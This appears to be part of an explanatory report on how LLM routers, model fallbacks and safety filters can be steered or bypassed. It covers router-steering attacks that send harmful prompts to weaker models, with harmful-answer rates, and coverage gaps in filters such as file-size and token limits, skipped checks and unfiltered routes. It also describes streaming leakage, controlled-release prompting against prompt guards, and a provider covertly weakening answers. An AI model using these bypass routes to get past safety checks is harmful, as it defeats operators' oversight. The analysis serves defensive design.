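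The same team's evidence about GPT-5's automatic mode is weaker, because ChatGPT does not reveal which model answered. Tang and colleagues asked 50 questions with and without added text that they had developed against OpenRouter, and had a language model compare the answers. It rated the answer to the question with added text better 64% of the time. If the text had no effect, a split at least that uneven would still occur about 6% of the time. The answers to questions with added text also looked more like those from GPT-5's slower "Thinking" mode. These results suggest that the text changed which model answered, but it could also have changed the answers without changing the model.

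A router's design may affect how easily attackers can steer it, though studies disagree about which design is safest. In *Life-Cycle Routing Vulnerabilities of LLM Router*, Lin, Ji and colleagues (2025) found that neural-network routers were the easiest to mislead and untrained routers, such as one that looks up similar questions, were the hardest. They also showed that someone could influence a router by submitting false ratings to the site that supplies its training data.

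All these attacks push questions towards more expensive models. The direct harm is a larger bill, which an operator can limit by capping how many expensive answers each user gets. If the more expensive model refuses more reliably, the attack reduces harmful compliance. The studies are relevant to safety because they show that users can control which model answers, a decision operators may have assumed was theirs. They do not show that steering questions towards cheaper models works equally well. Shafran and colleagues left to future work whether steering helps people get past content checks, and Tang and colleagues say they did not systematically study safety.

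### Steering towards the weaker model

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *RerouteGuard*, tested steering questions down to the weaker model as well as up to the stronger one. They applied the method of Shafran and colleagues to the four RouteLLM routers, using school maths problems. The method moved 86–99% of the questions that would have gone to the weaker model up to the stronger one. Its success rate in the downward direction ranged from 10% to 95%, depending on the router. The researchers think that added text tends to make a question look more complex, which makes it harder to steer the question to the weaker model. The router that looks up similar questions was among the easiest to steer upwards, contrary to what Lin and colleagues found.

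The team then asked each of 50 harmful questions plainly and in four jailbreak versions, for 250 prompts in total. Mixtral-8x7B, the weaker model, gave harmful answers to 76% of them, and GPT-4o to 10.4%. The table shows the most effective steering method for each router and compares the measured result with the one given by the mixture formula.

| Router | Sent to weaker model, before → after | Harmful answers, before → after | Formula's prediction after steering |
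|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix factorisation | 50.0% → 96.2% | 42.8% → 73.4% | 73.5% |
| Similar past questions | 50.4% → 72.6% | 45.2% → 58.9% | 58.0% |
| Llama-3 8B classifier | 50.0% → 67.0% | 40.4% → 50.8% | 54.4% |
| BERT | 50.0% → 61.4% | 45.2% → 52.4% | 50.7% |

For the matrix-factorisation router, the prediction is 0.962 × 76% + 0.038 × 10.4% = 73.5%, almost exactly what the team measured. The predictions for the other routers are off by up to four percentage points. Such errors can arise because the formula uses each model's average over all prompts, while a router may send one model the prompts that model is more likely to refuse.

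The results confirm that steering can make a service less safe, but the effect was large for only one of the four routers. Two of the three methods slightly reduced harmful answers on the Llama-3 router because they sent more prompts to GPT-4o. The researchers also started from an artificial baseline, setting each threshold so that about half the harmful prompts went to each model. Kassem and colleagues found that some routers already send nearly all harmful prompts to the weaker model, so steering those routers would change little. Neither team put a safety filter in front of the router.

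### The claim about GPT-5

In August 2025, the security company Adversa AI claimed in *PROMISQROUTE* that ChatGPT's GPT-5 could send requests to cheaper, less secure models, and that a few words were enough to exploit this and get past its safeguards. SecurityWeek's *GPT-5 Has a Vulnerability* publicized the claim. Zhang, Xu and colleagues cite it as a practical case but did not test it.

Fortune (2025) reports that OpenAI confirmed that GPT-5 in ChatGPT used several models and a router that switched to deeper reasoning when needed, so that part of the claim is well established. That does not mean the models had different safeguards, or that a user could choose the less safe one. There appears to be no public reply from OpenAI and no independent replication.

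The claim is hard to check from outside because the route is hidden. If a few added words get a harmful answer, they may have changed the route or made the same model more compliant. Telling these apart would require sending identical prompts to each model directly, or seeing OpenAI's routing logs. Shafran and colleagues found that plain instructions did little to steer the routers they tested, which casts some doubt on the claim, though they tested other routers and steered them towards stronger models. Until someone runs the direct comparison, the claim is best treated as an untested report by a company that sells AI security services. It also concerns a version of ChatGPT that is more than a year old.

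### Remedies

The most dependable remedy is to ensure that every model the router can reach refuses harmful requests reliably enough by itself. If h_weak equals h_strong, r drops out of the formula, and steering the router no longer affects harmful compliance. An operator who cannot retrain the models can test them and remove those that do badly.

Planning for the worst case may cost little. Suppose the operator wants harmful compliance to stay below 2%, and the stronger model answers 1% of harmful requests. If the operator trusts that r, the share of harmful requests sent to the weaker model, will stay at 0.7, the weaker model may answer up to (2% − 0.3 × 1%)/0.7 = 2.4% of them. If callers can push r to 1, the limit is 2%. A model that falls between these limits is hardly worth the risk. The main expense comes when the cheapest models exceed both limits, since removing them reduces the savings.

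A second remedy is to run the safety filter before the router, so that every request gets the same check whichever model answers it. If the operator attaches filters to individual models instead, the cheaper model may end up with a weaker filter or none. In the earlier worked example, 1,495 of 100,000 harmful requests got past the filter. If there is only an input filter and the models refuse those requests at their usual rates, the stronger model alone would answer about 15 of them, the 70/30 mixture 109, and a fully steered service about 150. The filter greatly reduces the number of harmful answers, but the steered service still gives ten times as many as the stronger model alone. All three numbers would be higher if the models are also more likely to answer requests that get past the filter, which may be the case.

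The router could also take risk into account. Zhang, Huang and colleagues built one, called SCRouter, that estimates the probability w that a request is security-sensitive. For each model, it predicts a usefulness score U and a security score S and combines them as

(1 − w)·U + w·S

SCRouter scores each model as (1 − w)U + wS, where U is usefulness, S is security and w is the weight given to security, then weighs that score against the cost. Suppose model A has U = 0.9 and S = 0.5, and model B has U = 0.7 and S = 0.95. At w = 0.1, A scores 0.86 and B scores 0.725. At w = 0.9, A scores 0.54 and B scores 0.925. SCRouter also sets a limit on the answer's length, which affects safety too. For one coding model, security was highest at a limit of 120 tokens, because refusals are short, while usefulness kept rising up to a limit of about 4,000.

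On security-sensitive requests, SCRouter achieved 72% of the improvement that a perfect router would make over random choice, compared with 39% for the best existing router. On requests from unfamiliar sources, its score fell to 47%. The main reason seems to be the estimate of w, which identified 99.6% of security-sensitive requests from familiar sources but only 74.2% from unfamiliar ones. The router therefore treated about a quarter of the security-sensitive requests from unfamiliar sources as ordinary questions. Attackers can choose unfamiliar wording, and the study did not test deliberate attempts to lower w. Zhang, Huang and colleagues describe SCRouter as "not a safety guarantee". Risk-based routing is useful where the models differ, but it adds another classifier that can be wrong.

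An operator can also try to detect steering. RerouteGuard, the detector in Zhang, Xu and colleagues' paper of the same name, compares each request with four normal ones and takes a majority vote, all in about 9 milliseconds. Its reported accuracy is over 99%. An ordinary safety filter did no better than chance, which is unsurprising because a harmless question with odd text attached is still harmless.

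The 99% figure comes from harmless questions that the researchers had altered to reach the more expensive model. They did not test the detector on harmful requests steered towards the weaker model, so the figure is weak evidence about safety. When attackers had full access to the detector and adapted to it, about 30% of their attempts still succeeded. The paper gives an average false-alarm rate below 2.5% in one place and below 4% in another. As with account bans, false alarms at these rates would far outnumber real cases if steered requests are rare.

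An operator worried about safety could send flagged requests to the model that refuses most reliably instead of blocking them, so that a false alarm costs only a little money. But if that model is also the expensive one, people could run up the operator's bill by getting requests flagged, so the operator would still need to cap the number of expensive answers per user.

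## Sending flagged requests to a less capable model

When a safety filter flags a request, the service can send it to a less capable model instead of refusing it, and return that model's answer. An innocent user flagged by mistake then gets a somewhat worse answer rather than none. But an attacker who is correctly flagged also gets an answer, so this fallback works only if the second model can't or won't give dangerous help.

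### When a weaker answer is better than a refusal

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 with this design and called an answer from the less capable model "a far better experience than an outright refusal". Because false alarms are less disruptive to users, the provider can flag more requests, which benefits safety.

Take a group of similar requests, a few harmful and most innocent. Let V_s and V_w be what the stronger and weaker models' answers are worth to an innocent user, and H_s and H_w the damage to expect if a harmful request goes to each model. Refusing the whole group does more good than harm if

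harmful requests per innocent request > V_s / H_s

Falling back is better than letting the stronger model answer if

harmful requests per innocent request > (V_s − V_w) / (H_s − H_w)

Suppose, in arbitrary units, that answering an innocent request has a value of 10 with the stronger model and 8 with the weaker one, while answering a harmful request does 2,000 units of harm with the stronger model and 200 with the weaker one. Refusing flagged requests is then worthwhile once they include one harmful request for every 200 innocent ones, and sending them to the weaker model is worthwhile once they include one for every 900. If the weaker model instead does 1,900 units of harm, the threshold for using it rises to one for every 50. Fallback therefore justifies a broader filter than refusal does only if switching to the weaker model reduces harm by a larger percentage than it reduces usefulness.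 For that, the weaker model must lack the dangerous capability and have adequate safeguards of its own.

### How weak the second model is

Fable 5 originally sent flagged requests to Claude Opus 4.8. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Opus 4.8 lacks the reasoning capabilities to complete the high-risk requests. Test results in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) make this more precise by comparing Opus 4.8 with Mythos 5, a version of Fable 5 that lacks the cybersecurity filters and is available only to selected partners.

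| Task | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Turn known Firefox crashes into a working exploit | 88.4% | 8.8% |
| Complete steps towards an exploit in Chrome's JavaScript engine | 78% | 40% |
| Find a flaw in open-source software and gain some control over its memory | 32.4% | 18.2% |
| Reproduce a known flaw from a description | 83.8% | 78.1% |

Opus 4.8 is far behind at building working exploits, the most dangerous of these tasks, but nearly level at reproducing flaws that someone has already described.

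Opus 4.8's safeguards are also uneven. Across general policy areas, it gave harmless responses to 97.5% of harmful requests and Fable 5 to 96.9%, so switching to Opus 4.8 doesn't make harmful responses more likely there. In cybersecurity, an automated attacker got Opus 4.8 to complete 57% of a set of short tasks, compared with 5% for Fable 5. Most of these tasks were simple, and Anthropic designed them so that older models could usually do them. The 5% may still understate what someone could do in Anthropic's app, because the automated attacker had to back up or start again whenever the filter blocked it, whereas the app would hand the flagged request to Opus 4.8.

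Anyone can choose Opus 4.8 directly, so falling back to it gives attackers little they didn't already have. The exception is any work Fable 5 does before the filter flags a request. On the Chrome test, the filter flagged 407 of 410 attempts, but only after 27 turns on average. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the app reruns the blocked request on an Opus model in the same conversation. Opus could therefore build on whatever Fable 5 had written by then.

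Anthropic concludes that Fable 5 with its filters performs almost identically to Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks. It infers this from how consistently the filters fire, and the system card gives no cyber scores for the two models working in sequence. When Anthropic blocked flagged requests instead of sending them to Opus 4.8, Fable 5 made no progress on the cyber evaluations, so the turns it completes before a filter fires may contribute little.

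### Fable 5 from June to August 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. A small detector read the model's activations on all traffic and passed anything suspicious to a separate language model, which helped decide whether to block it. If the filters flagged a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or one that looked like distillation, the app sent it to Opus 4.8 and told the user. Developers using the API got a refusal with a reason, unless they had set up a fallback.

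Anthropic treated requests about building frontier language models differently. Fable 5 would still answer them, but less well and without the user knowing. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) preserves the original passage. The methods for weakening the answers included changing the prompt, steering the model's activations and adding a small set of extra trained weights. Anthropic estimated this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. It wanted to avoid speeding up rival developers who might build equally risky systems with weaker safeguards.

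Researchers and developers objected within hours. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the critics included safety researchers who usually side with the company. Dean Ball, a policy analyst and former White House adviser, wrote that the policy strengthened the argument that AI safety was a pretext for monopoly. By 10 June Anthropic had apologised and promised to make the safeguard visible. It revised the system card the next day, and flagged requests on this subject now fall back to an Opus model, as other flagged requests do.

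On 12 June the US government put export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after learning that the Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The controls required Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using the models. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July with the retrained filter.

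Amazon's technique had led Fable 5 to find several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an exploit. Anthropic says that Opus 4.8 could find the same vulnerabilities and that every model it tested, including the much smaller Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic had a large stake in the dispute, and this is its own account. If Anthropic is right, the retrained filter did little to reduce the risk from this technique, because it sends blocked requests to a model that can do the same work, though Opus 4.8's own filters may stop some of those requests.

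At launch, Fable 5's biology filter caught almost every question on the subject. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 7 August 2026) describes a narrower version. The company rewrote the rules that define what the filter should catch, consulted experts, and retrained the filter on new examples. In Anthropic's tests, these changes cut biology fallbacks by about 85%. Fable 5 now answers many more everyday health questions, while requests on virology, toxicology and molecular design go to Opus 5.

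Offensive cybersecurity requests still go to the older Opus 4.8. Anthropic does not explain why it routes these requests differently, but a second model only has to be weak in the subject of the flagged request. According to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, Opus 5 also has a cyber filter that falls back to Opus 4.8, so sending these requests to Opus 5 first might only add a step. A provider that upgrades its second model has to retest whether the new one is weak enough.

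### The safety margin and its false alarms

Anthropic sets its filters to flag some requests that are probably harmless. It calls this the safety margin, and made it larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. A wider margin lets fewer harmful requests through. It also limits what minor jailbreaks can achieve, because a prompt that slightly shifts the filter's verdict may unlock only requests in the margin, which are probably harmless.

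These safeguards hinder legitimate work. Anthropic says it blocks a large fraction of low-risk requests that could be used for attack or defence, such as requests to look for vulnerabilities that other tools can already find.

Suppose a filter checks 100,000 requests about computer security, of which 100 are harmful. With a narrow margin, it misses six harmful requests and flags 1,000 innocent ones. With a wide margin, it misses one and flags 5,000. The wide margin catches five more harmful requests but adds 4,000 false alarms, or 800 for each extra harmful request caught. With the values used above (V_w = 8 and H_w = 200), that ratio would justify sending the extra flagged requests to the weaker model, but not refusing them.

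At launch, Anthropic reported that early data showed fallbacks in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. If each session has 20 requests and each request has a 0.25% chance of being flagged, about 4.9% of sessions will include a fallback, and most users will hardly notice. But the average would also be 5% if one user in twenty worked in security or biology and had a fallback in every session. Anthropic advises against using Fable 5 for professional biology research. The 85% reduction in August applies only to biology and was reported without an absolute rate, so it does not show how far the overall figure has fallen.

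A false alarm can also affect more than one answer. After a fallback, the app stays on Opus for the rest of the conversation unless the user switches back. If she does, the filter may trigger again because the original request is still in the conversation.

### Rerouting in OpenAI's Codex

OpenAI used a similar design for GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it treated as having High cybersecurity capability under its own risk framework. Automated monitors looked for suspicious activity and sent high-risk traffic to GPT-5.2. OpenAI expected this to affect a very small portion of traffic and acknowledged that legitimate work might sometimes be rerouted. Some checks applied to whole accounts, so a flag could also affect a user's unrelated work. OpenAI said it planned to check individual requests instead in most cases. Users could regain access to GPT-5.3-Codex by joining a programme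 that verified their identity.

When the rerouting began, only an early test version of Codex's command-line tool notified users that another model had answered. On 12 February 2026, a subscriber wrote in *Ask HN* (2026) that Codex had suddenly become slower and felt very different. After turning on logging, the subscriber found that GPT-5.2 had answered. The log does not show whether the filter had flagged something suspicious or made a mistake. In *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user complained that an algorithm was passing judgement on customers.

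### The argument for hidden safeguards

Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, quotes Anthropic's reasons for hiding the restriction on AI development. The company said that people can probe visible safeguards, which therefore have to be robust, and that this takes time. It could target a hidden safeguard more narrowly and release it quickly with few false positives. The argument has three premises:

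1. People can probe a filter if they can see its decisions.
2. Probing helps them improve their attacks.
3. Hiding the decisions prevents probing.

Premise 1 is clearly true, since a user can tell from each visible decision whether an attempt got through. There is also evidence for premise 2. The automated attack that took about 660,000 queries worked by learning from the filter's responses. Testers from the UK AI Security Institute got Fable 5 to answer single harmful cyber questions within a few hours, and made partial progress on longer tasks after about two more days.

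The filters remained useful even though their decisions were visible. In a public competition, people made about 100,000 attempts to get past very similar filters on Opus 4.8. They found two ways to complete particular tasks but no general method. This was an easier test than a real attack, because participants could not automate their attempts through the API or rewind a conversation after a block.

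Premise 3 is the weakest. Hiding the decision slows probing, but the quality of the answers can still reveal it. Suppose someone asks 20 questions with known answers, and the model normally gets 80% right but gets 50% right when the safeguard is active. If they conclude that the safeguard is active whenever the model gets 13 or fewer right, they will be correct about 91% of the time when it is off and 94% of the time when it is on. Learning the decision therefore takes about 20 requests, compared with one if it were disclosed. An attacker who plans thousands of attempts can send that many, but a researcher with one question can't use this test because she doesn't know the answer.

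The test would often be harder than in this example. Checking advice on how to train a large model may require an expensive experiment, and the differences may be small. Tang and colleagues could not establish from ChatGPT's answers alone which model had written them. But the timing of answers can also reveal a switch, as the Codex subscriber noticed, because the second model cannot reuse the first model's prefix cache and has to process the conversation from the start. Anthropic's hidden safeguard avoided this clue by weakening Fable 5 instead of switching models.

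Secretly sending flagged requests to a weaker model harms honest users most. A user who sees a refusal can rephrase the request, complain or use another product, but one who unknowingly gets a deliberately weakened answer may rely on it. A developer whose application suddenly performs worse may spend days looking for a fault in her own code.

Secrecy also hides the safeguard's mistakes from the provider. Anthropic expected very few false positives, but users could not report one they did not know about. Similarly, independent testers who find that a model is bad at designing AI chips can't tell whether it lacks the skill or the safeguard has suppressed it, so their results may be wrong about both the model's capabilities and the safeguard's reliability.

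A provider whose filter is not yet precise can also release a model quickly by making the filter broad and visible, then narrowing it later. Anthropic did this in biology, starting with a very broad filter and narrowing it two months later. This annoyed many more people than the hidden safeguard would have affected, but they knew what had happened and could choose another model.

### What refusals and error codes reveal

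Even a provider that discloses every fallback has to decide how much detail to give. Anthropic's API returns the category of a refusal, such as cybersecurity or biology. This helps developers explain the refusal to users, but an attacker can also use it to see which filter to work on. If a refusal comes partway through an answer, the attacker also learns that the earlier part passed the filter.

OpenAI's API returns the error code "cyber_policy", which shows that the flag concerns cybersecurity but not what triggered it. According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, the code can also mean that the customer has lost access to the model because of repeated suspicious activity. The suspension may cover the customer's entire organisation, unless the customer gives OpenAI a separate identifier for each end user.

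Error codes can also be wrong. During one outage, OpenAI found that Codex users who had not exceeded their limits were getting HTTP 429, the standard code for too many requests, because a service that supports rate limiting had failed. An outsider who treats every error as a decision about the request will draw some false conclusions, and so will a developer debugging a broken application.

A reasonable compromise is to tell users that the filter flagged their request, which broad subject it concerned and which model answered. They don't need the filter's score, its threshold or the passage that triggered it. The provider can keep those details in restricted logs and share them with vetted testers.

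A provider can also make probing more expensive. Anthropic charges for some requests that its filters block before the model writes anything, and says the charge is meant to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards. At Fable 5's launch price of $10 per million input tokens, 660,000 blocked requests of 1,000 tokens each would cost $6,600. The earlier campaign of that size cost $330 against a different filter. An innocent user would pay one cent for a false alarm on a request of the same length. If an attacker used a stolen key, its owner would be charged instead. Anthropic applies the charge to biology, distillation and frontier AI development, where it reports the fewest false positives. Cybersecurity requests blocked before any output remain free.

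## Which content the filter checks, and when

Fallbacks, charges and bans all depend on a flag, and a filter can flag only the content it checks. A service may check typed text, for example, but skip an attached photo. The filter must also return its verdict before a user reads the answer or an agent acts on it. Unchecked content and late verdicts both lower coverage, no matter how accurate the filter is.

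### Content that never reaches the filter

Providers document many of these gaps themselves. The table draws on Google Cloud's documentation for its Model Armor filter, Microsoft's *Guardrails & controls for Models sold by Azure (classic)*, and Kong's *AI AWS Guardrails Policy*, which explains how to connect Kong's gateway to Amazon's filter.

| Filter and how it is connected | What it leaves unchecked |
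|---|---|
| Model Armor, called directly | Files and images over 4 MB; web addresses after the first 256 |
| Model Armor in Gemini Enterprise | Images, including those inside documents |
| Model Armor in the Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform | Documents, images and streamed answers |
| Azure's filter on serverless deployments | Requests through any interface other than Microsoft's Model Inference API |
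| Amazon's filter, connected through Kong | The model's answers, unless the operator changes the default |

Long texts are another gap. Model Armor's filters for jailbreaks and harmful content have a limit of 65,536 tokens, or about 262,000 characters, and some current models accept prompts fifteen times as long. If a text exceeds the limit and the filter finds no match, Model Armor returns EXECUTION_SKIPPED instead of NO_MATCH_FOUND. This lets an application tell an unfinished check from a clean result, but an application that blocks only on MATCH_FOUND will treat a skipped check as a pass. Google Cloud explains that when developers call Model Armor directly, the filter only reports what it finds, so they have to write the blocking rule themselves.

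Users decide how large their files are, so they can bypass the filter by accident or on purpose. The airline could prevent this by refusing uploads over 4 MB. It could also split long texts into parts that fit, though the filter might then miss content that is harmful only when the parts are read together.

A filter that reads questions and answers separately can miss harmful answers. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes an Anthropic system with one classifier that read the prompt and another that read the answer as the model wrote it. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) report in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that some harmful answers looked harmless without the question. They replaced the pair with an "exchange classifier", which reads the answer together with the conversation. Testers had found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 attempts against the old pair. They found 2 in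 226,000 attempts against the new filter, about half the rate. The new filter used 50% more computing power because a larger model now read the answers.

A filter can also perform poorly on content that it does check. Microsoft trained and tested its main text categories in eight languages and warns that quality may vary in others. Where quality is lower, the filter still checks the text but has a higher miss rate, so an operator has to test for this separately from coverage.

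### Settings that weaken the filter

Azure's filter blocks content of medium severity and above by default, according to Microsoft's *Configure content filters*. Turning the filter off normally requires Microsoft's approval. For serverless deployments, however, the classic version of Microsoft's portal has an on/off switch, and the documentation doesn't mention needing approval to use it.

An administrator can also weaken the filter by mistake, because Microsoft's descriptions of the thresholds are reversed. Microsoft calls "Low" the least restrictive setting, although it flags everything from low severity upwards, and calls "High" the most restrictive, although it flags only the most severe content. An administrator who relied on these descriptions to choose the strictest filter would get the weakest one.

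An agent's own guardrail fully overrides the guardrail of the model it uses. If the airline gives its model a strict filter but its agent a looser one, only the looser one applies. In December 2025, a customer reported on Microsoft's support forum that a custom filter worked in the portal's test window but not when an agent called the same model. Varshney (2025), a moderator for Microsoft, replied that the classic agent workflow might not apply such filters consistently. This is a single report, but a good reason to test the filter along the route that users take.

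Kong's gateway has a mode that records matches without blocking anything, which helps operators find false alarms before new rules take effect. If an operator forgets to switch this mode off, the gateway will keep logging matches without blocking them.

### One model on several clouds

A model keeps its trained refusals on every cloud that runs it, but its filters can differ from one cloud to another.

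Microsoft offers Claude on its cloud as a marketplace product, but applies its own filter only to models it sells directly. It refers customers who ask how it screens Claude for harmful content to Anthropic's documentation. Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry* mentions that Anthropic's safety systems flag content on Foundry for review. If the airline switched from an OpenAI model to Claude in the same portal, it would therefore apparently lose Microsoft's filter and any settings it had chosen. Anthropic's safeguards would remain, but they may cover different subjects.

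How a refused request is retried also depends on the cloud. On Anthropic's own API and its Claude Platform on AWS, a developer can name up to three other models, and the service retries the request on each in turn. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* notes that this is not available on Amazon Bedrock, Google's Vertex AI or Microsoft Foundry, where the customer's software must retry the request. AWS's *Claude Fable 5.1* lists Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 as the models on which such a retry is discounted. But a customer who writes the retry code could send flagged requests to any model, including one with weaker safeguards.

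AWS does not bill customers for Fable 5 requests that the filter blocks before the model starts writing. Anthropic charges for some of these requests on its own API to deter repeated attacks, so that deterrent appears to be missing on Bedrock.

### Grok's image restrictions

Grok, the xAI chatbot built into the social network X, is a clear recent example of a safeguard that covered one route and not another. In January 2026, people were using it to turn photos of women, and sometimes children, into sexualised images. One study counted about 6,700 such images an hour.

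X's first response was to limit image generation and editing to paying subscribers. Thubron, in *Grok image generation is now paywalled on X amid AI "undressing" controversy*, reports that the limit applied only when users addressed Grok in public replies. People without a subscription could still edit images on X's website and in its app, and the separate Grok app had not changed. A paywall is not a content filter, but this one failed in the same way as a filter with a coverage gap, because users could reach the same image generator through routes that X had not restricted.

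In the middle of the month, X announced that it had stopped "the Grok account" from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, even for subscribers. It also promised to block such images in countries where they are illegal, including the UK. Thubron, in *X blocks Grok from generating revealing images of real people*, cites tests by The Verge, which found that free accounts in the UK could still produce them through X's apps and websites. These failures are harder to classify because some requests succeeded only after The Verge reworded them, so a filter may have checked them and failed to block them. If so, extending the filter to more routes would not fix the problem.

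In June, Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d'héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) cited a Wired investigation that found dozens of non-consensual sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician on Grok's website. Checking new requests doesn't catch images that a service already stores, so those need a separate check. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, estimated the legal risks from Grok at more than €460 million in a stock-market filing. In November, Hutchinson's *Elon Musk's Grok AI faces legal challenges over nudification* (2026) reported that several plaintiffs accuse the chatbot of making naked images from childhood photos of them.

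### Checking an answer before or after sending it

An output filter that waits for the whole answer has the most text to judge, but the user sees nothing while it waits. At 80 tokens a second, a 400-token answer takes five seconds to write.

By default, Amazon Bedrock and Azure hold back each chunk of an answer until the filter has checked it, which is called buffered or synchronous checking. With asynchronous checking, the service sends the text immediately, checks it in the background, and stops the answer if the filter flags any of it. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* warns that users may see inappropriate content before the scan is complete.

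Microsoft's *Content streaming* recommends buffering for public chatbots in regulated industries and suggests asynchronous checking for internal development tools and writing assistants. In 2023, Microsoft offered asynchronous checking only to approved customers because some harmful text might get through. All customers can now turn it on.

The cost of buffering is easy to calculate. Suppose the model writes v = 80 tokens a second, each chunk has B = 50 tokens (the example in Kong's documentation), and a check takes d = 0.5 seconds. The first words then appear after

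B/v + d = 0.625 + 0.5 = 1.125 seconds

The model keeps writing during each check, so the delays do not add up, and the end of the answer arrives only half a second late. Smaller chunks bring the first words sooner, but if chunks are shorter than v·d = 40 tokens, the model fills them faster than the filter can check them. With 20-token chunks, a filter that checks one at a time would need more than ten seconds for the 400-token answer. It would also make 20 calls instead of 8, and the operator may have to pay for each one.

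### How much an asynchronous check lets through

With asynchronous checking, the user receives

v·d = 80 × 0.5 = 40 tokens

while the filter is deciding, or about 30 words. If the filter also waits for a full chunk before it starts, harmful text at the beginning of that chunk is already 50 tokens old. The user can then receive up to B + v·d = 90 tokens. A faster model makes this worse. At 400 tokens a second, the same half-second check lets 200 tokens through.

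Microsoft guarantees that its asynchronous filter will signal a violation within about 1,000 characters of the offending text. At four characters per token, that is 250 tokens, or just over three seconds of output at 80 tokens a second.

The harm done by text released before it is checked depends on what the text contains. The first 90 tokens of a long technical answer may be useless to an attacker, but 90 tokens are more than enough for someone's home address or an abusive message to a child. Amazon's filter cannot mask personal data in asynchronous mode, presumably because the data may already be on the screen. Microsoft warns that copyrighted text flagged after its release may fall outside the company's commitment to protect customers from copyright claims.

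Microsoft advises developers to remove flagged text from the screen. This helps readers who didn't want to see it, but someone who asked for it can copy the text first or use software that ignores the flag.

Buffering does not always stop users from seeing part of a harmful answer, because a filter may approve the opening before the answer becomes harmful. AWS's documentation for Fable 5 distinguishes refusals before the model starts from responses "blocked after partial output". In the second case, customers pay for the tokens the model wrote before the block.

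Judging unfinished text also makes a filter harder to train. Suppose two answers begin with the same harmless paragraph, and only one goes on to something dangerous. If the training data labels every token of the dangerous answer as harmful, the filter learns to give the shared paragraph a 50% chance of harm. Cunningham and colleagues avoid this by giving the token at position t a weight proportional to

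exp(z_t / τ)

Here z_t is the filter's harm score at that point, and τ controls how strongly the weights favour high scores. Tokens with low scores count for little, so the filter can pass the opening paragraph without a penalty. The researchers also average the scores over 16 tokens during training, so that a single odd word does not block an answer. Averaging probably delays a correct verdict slightly, since 16 tokens take a fifth of a second at 80 tokens a second.

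### Why a tool call has to wait

The filter has to finish checking a tool call before the agent carries it out, because an operator can delete text from a screen but often cannot undo an agent's action. If the airline's agent wrongly cancels a ticket on a full flight, another traveller may have taken the seat before the filter flags the cancellation. The instruction to cancel might be only 100 characters long, so a signal that arrives within 1,000 characters could easily come too late.

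Waiting is also less of a burden with tool calls, because the software can't carry out a half-written call and has to wait for the whole thing anyway. The check adds only half a second. Skipping it for tools that only look things up is risky, because a request to an outside website can contain private data, which can't be taken back once sent. Microsoft's filter checks tool calls only if the operator includes that check in the agent's guardrail.

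### Why filters are cheaper than the models they guard

Nearly all requests are harmless, so a filter as large as the main model would roughly double the cost of answering ordinary questions. A filter can be smaller because it only has to give a verdict, and it can read a finished text in one pass instead of writing an answer token by token.

A model performs about two arithmetic operations per parameter to process one token. A filter with 4 billion parameters therefore needs about 8 billion operations per token. If it checks content for a model with 27 billion parameters, which needs about 54 billion, it adds about 15% to the computation for each token it processes.

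A linear probe needs much less computation. It takes the activations that the main model has already computed, multiplies each by a trained weight and adds up the results. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 operations per token, or one twenty-thousandth of what the small filter needs.

A filter that uses less compute than the model behind it cannot work out everything the model can. In *Bypassing Prompt Guards in Production with Controlled-Release Prompting*, Fairoze, Garg and colleagues (2025) exploited this gap on four major chat platforms and found that reliable detection took 3 to 70 times as long.

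### Two-stage filters

A provider can keep most of the savings and still use a capable filter on the requests that need it. In a two-stage design, like the one that guards Fable 5, a first stage that uses little compute checks everything, and a second stage that uses much more checks only what looks suspicious.

Let c1 and c2 be the cost of running each stage on a request, as a share of the main model's cost, and let q be the share of traffic that the first stage passes on. Let r1 be the share of harmful requests that the first stage passes on, and r2 the share of those that the second stage blocks. Then

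extra compute = c1 + q·c2

recall = r1·r2

where recall is the share of all harmful requests that the system blocks. With c1 = 1%, q = 5%, c2 = 25%, r1 = 0.98 and r2 = 0.95, the extra compute is 1% + 0.05 × 25% = 2.25%, and the recall is 0.98 × 0.95 = 93.1%.

Running the second stage on every request would take 25% extra compute and catch 95% of harmful requests. The two-stage design uses 91% less extra compute, but the share of harmful requests it misses rises from 5% to 6.9%. The provider could use some of the saved compute to improve the second stage. If doubling c2 to 50% raised r2 to 0.99, the two-stage system would catch 97% of harmful requests for 3.5% extra compute, which is more than the original second stage catches on its own, and with less compute.

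However good the second stage is, recall cannot exceed r1, which is in effect the second stage's coverage.

The calculation also depends on how the provider measured r2. If it measured 95% on all harmful requests, rather than only those the first stage passes on, multiplying the two figures is correct only if the stages' mistakes are independent. The true recall could range from 93%, if the stages never miss the same request, to 95%, if the second stage would also miss every request that the first one misses.

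### Anthropic's version

Cunningham and colleagues built two such systems to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In the earlier one, the first stage was a language model that used about a third as much compute as the second stage and passed on roughly 10% of traffic. By the formula, the first stage should account for (1/3) / (1/3 + 0.1) = 77% of the total compute, which matches the figure they report. Reducing the first stage's compute was therefore the best way to save more, and they replaced it with a linear probe.

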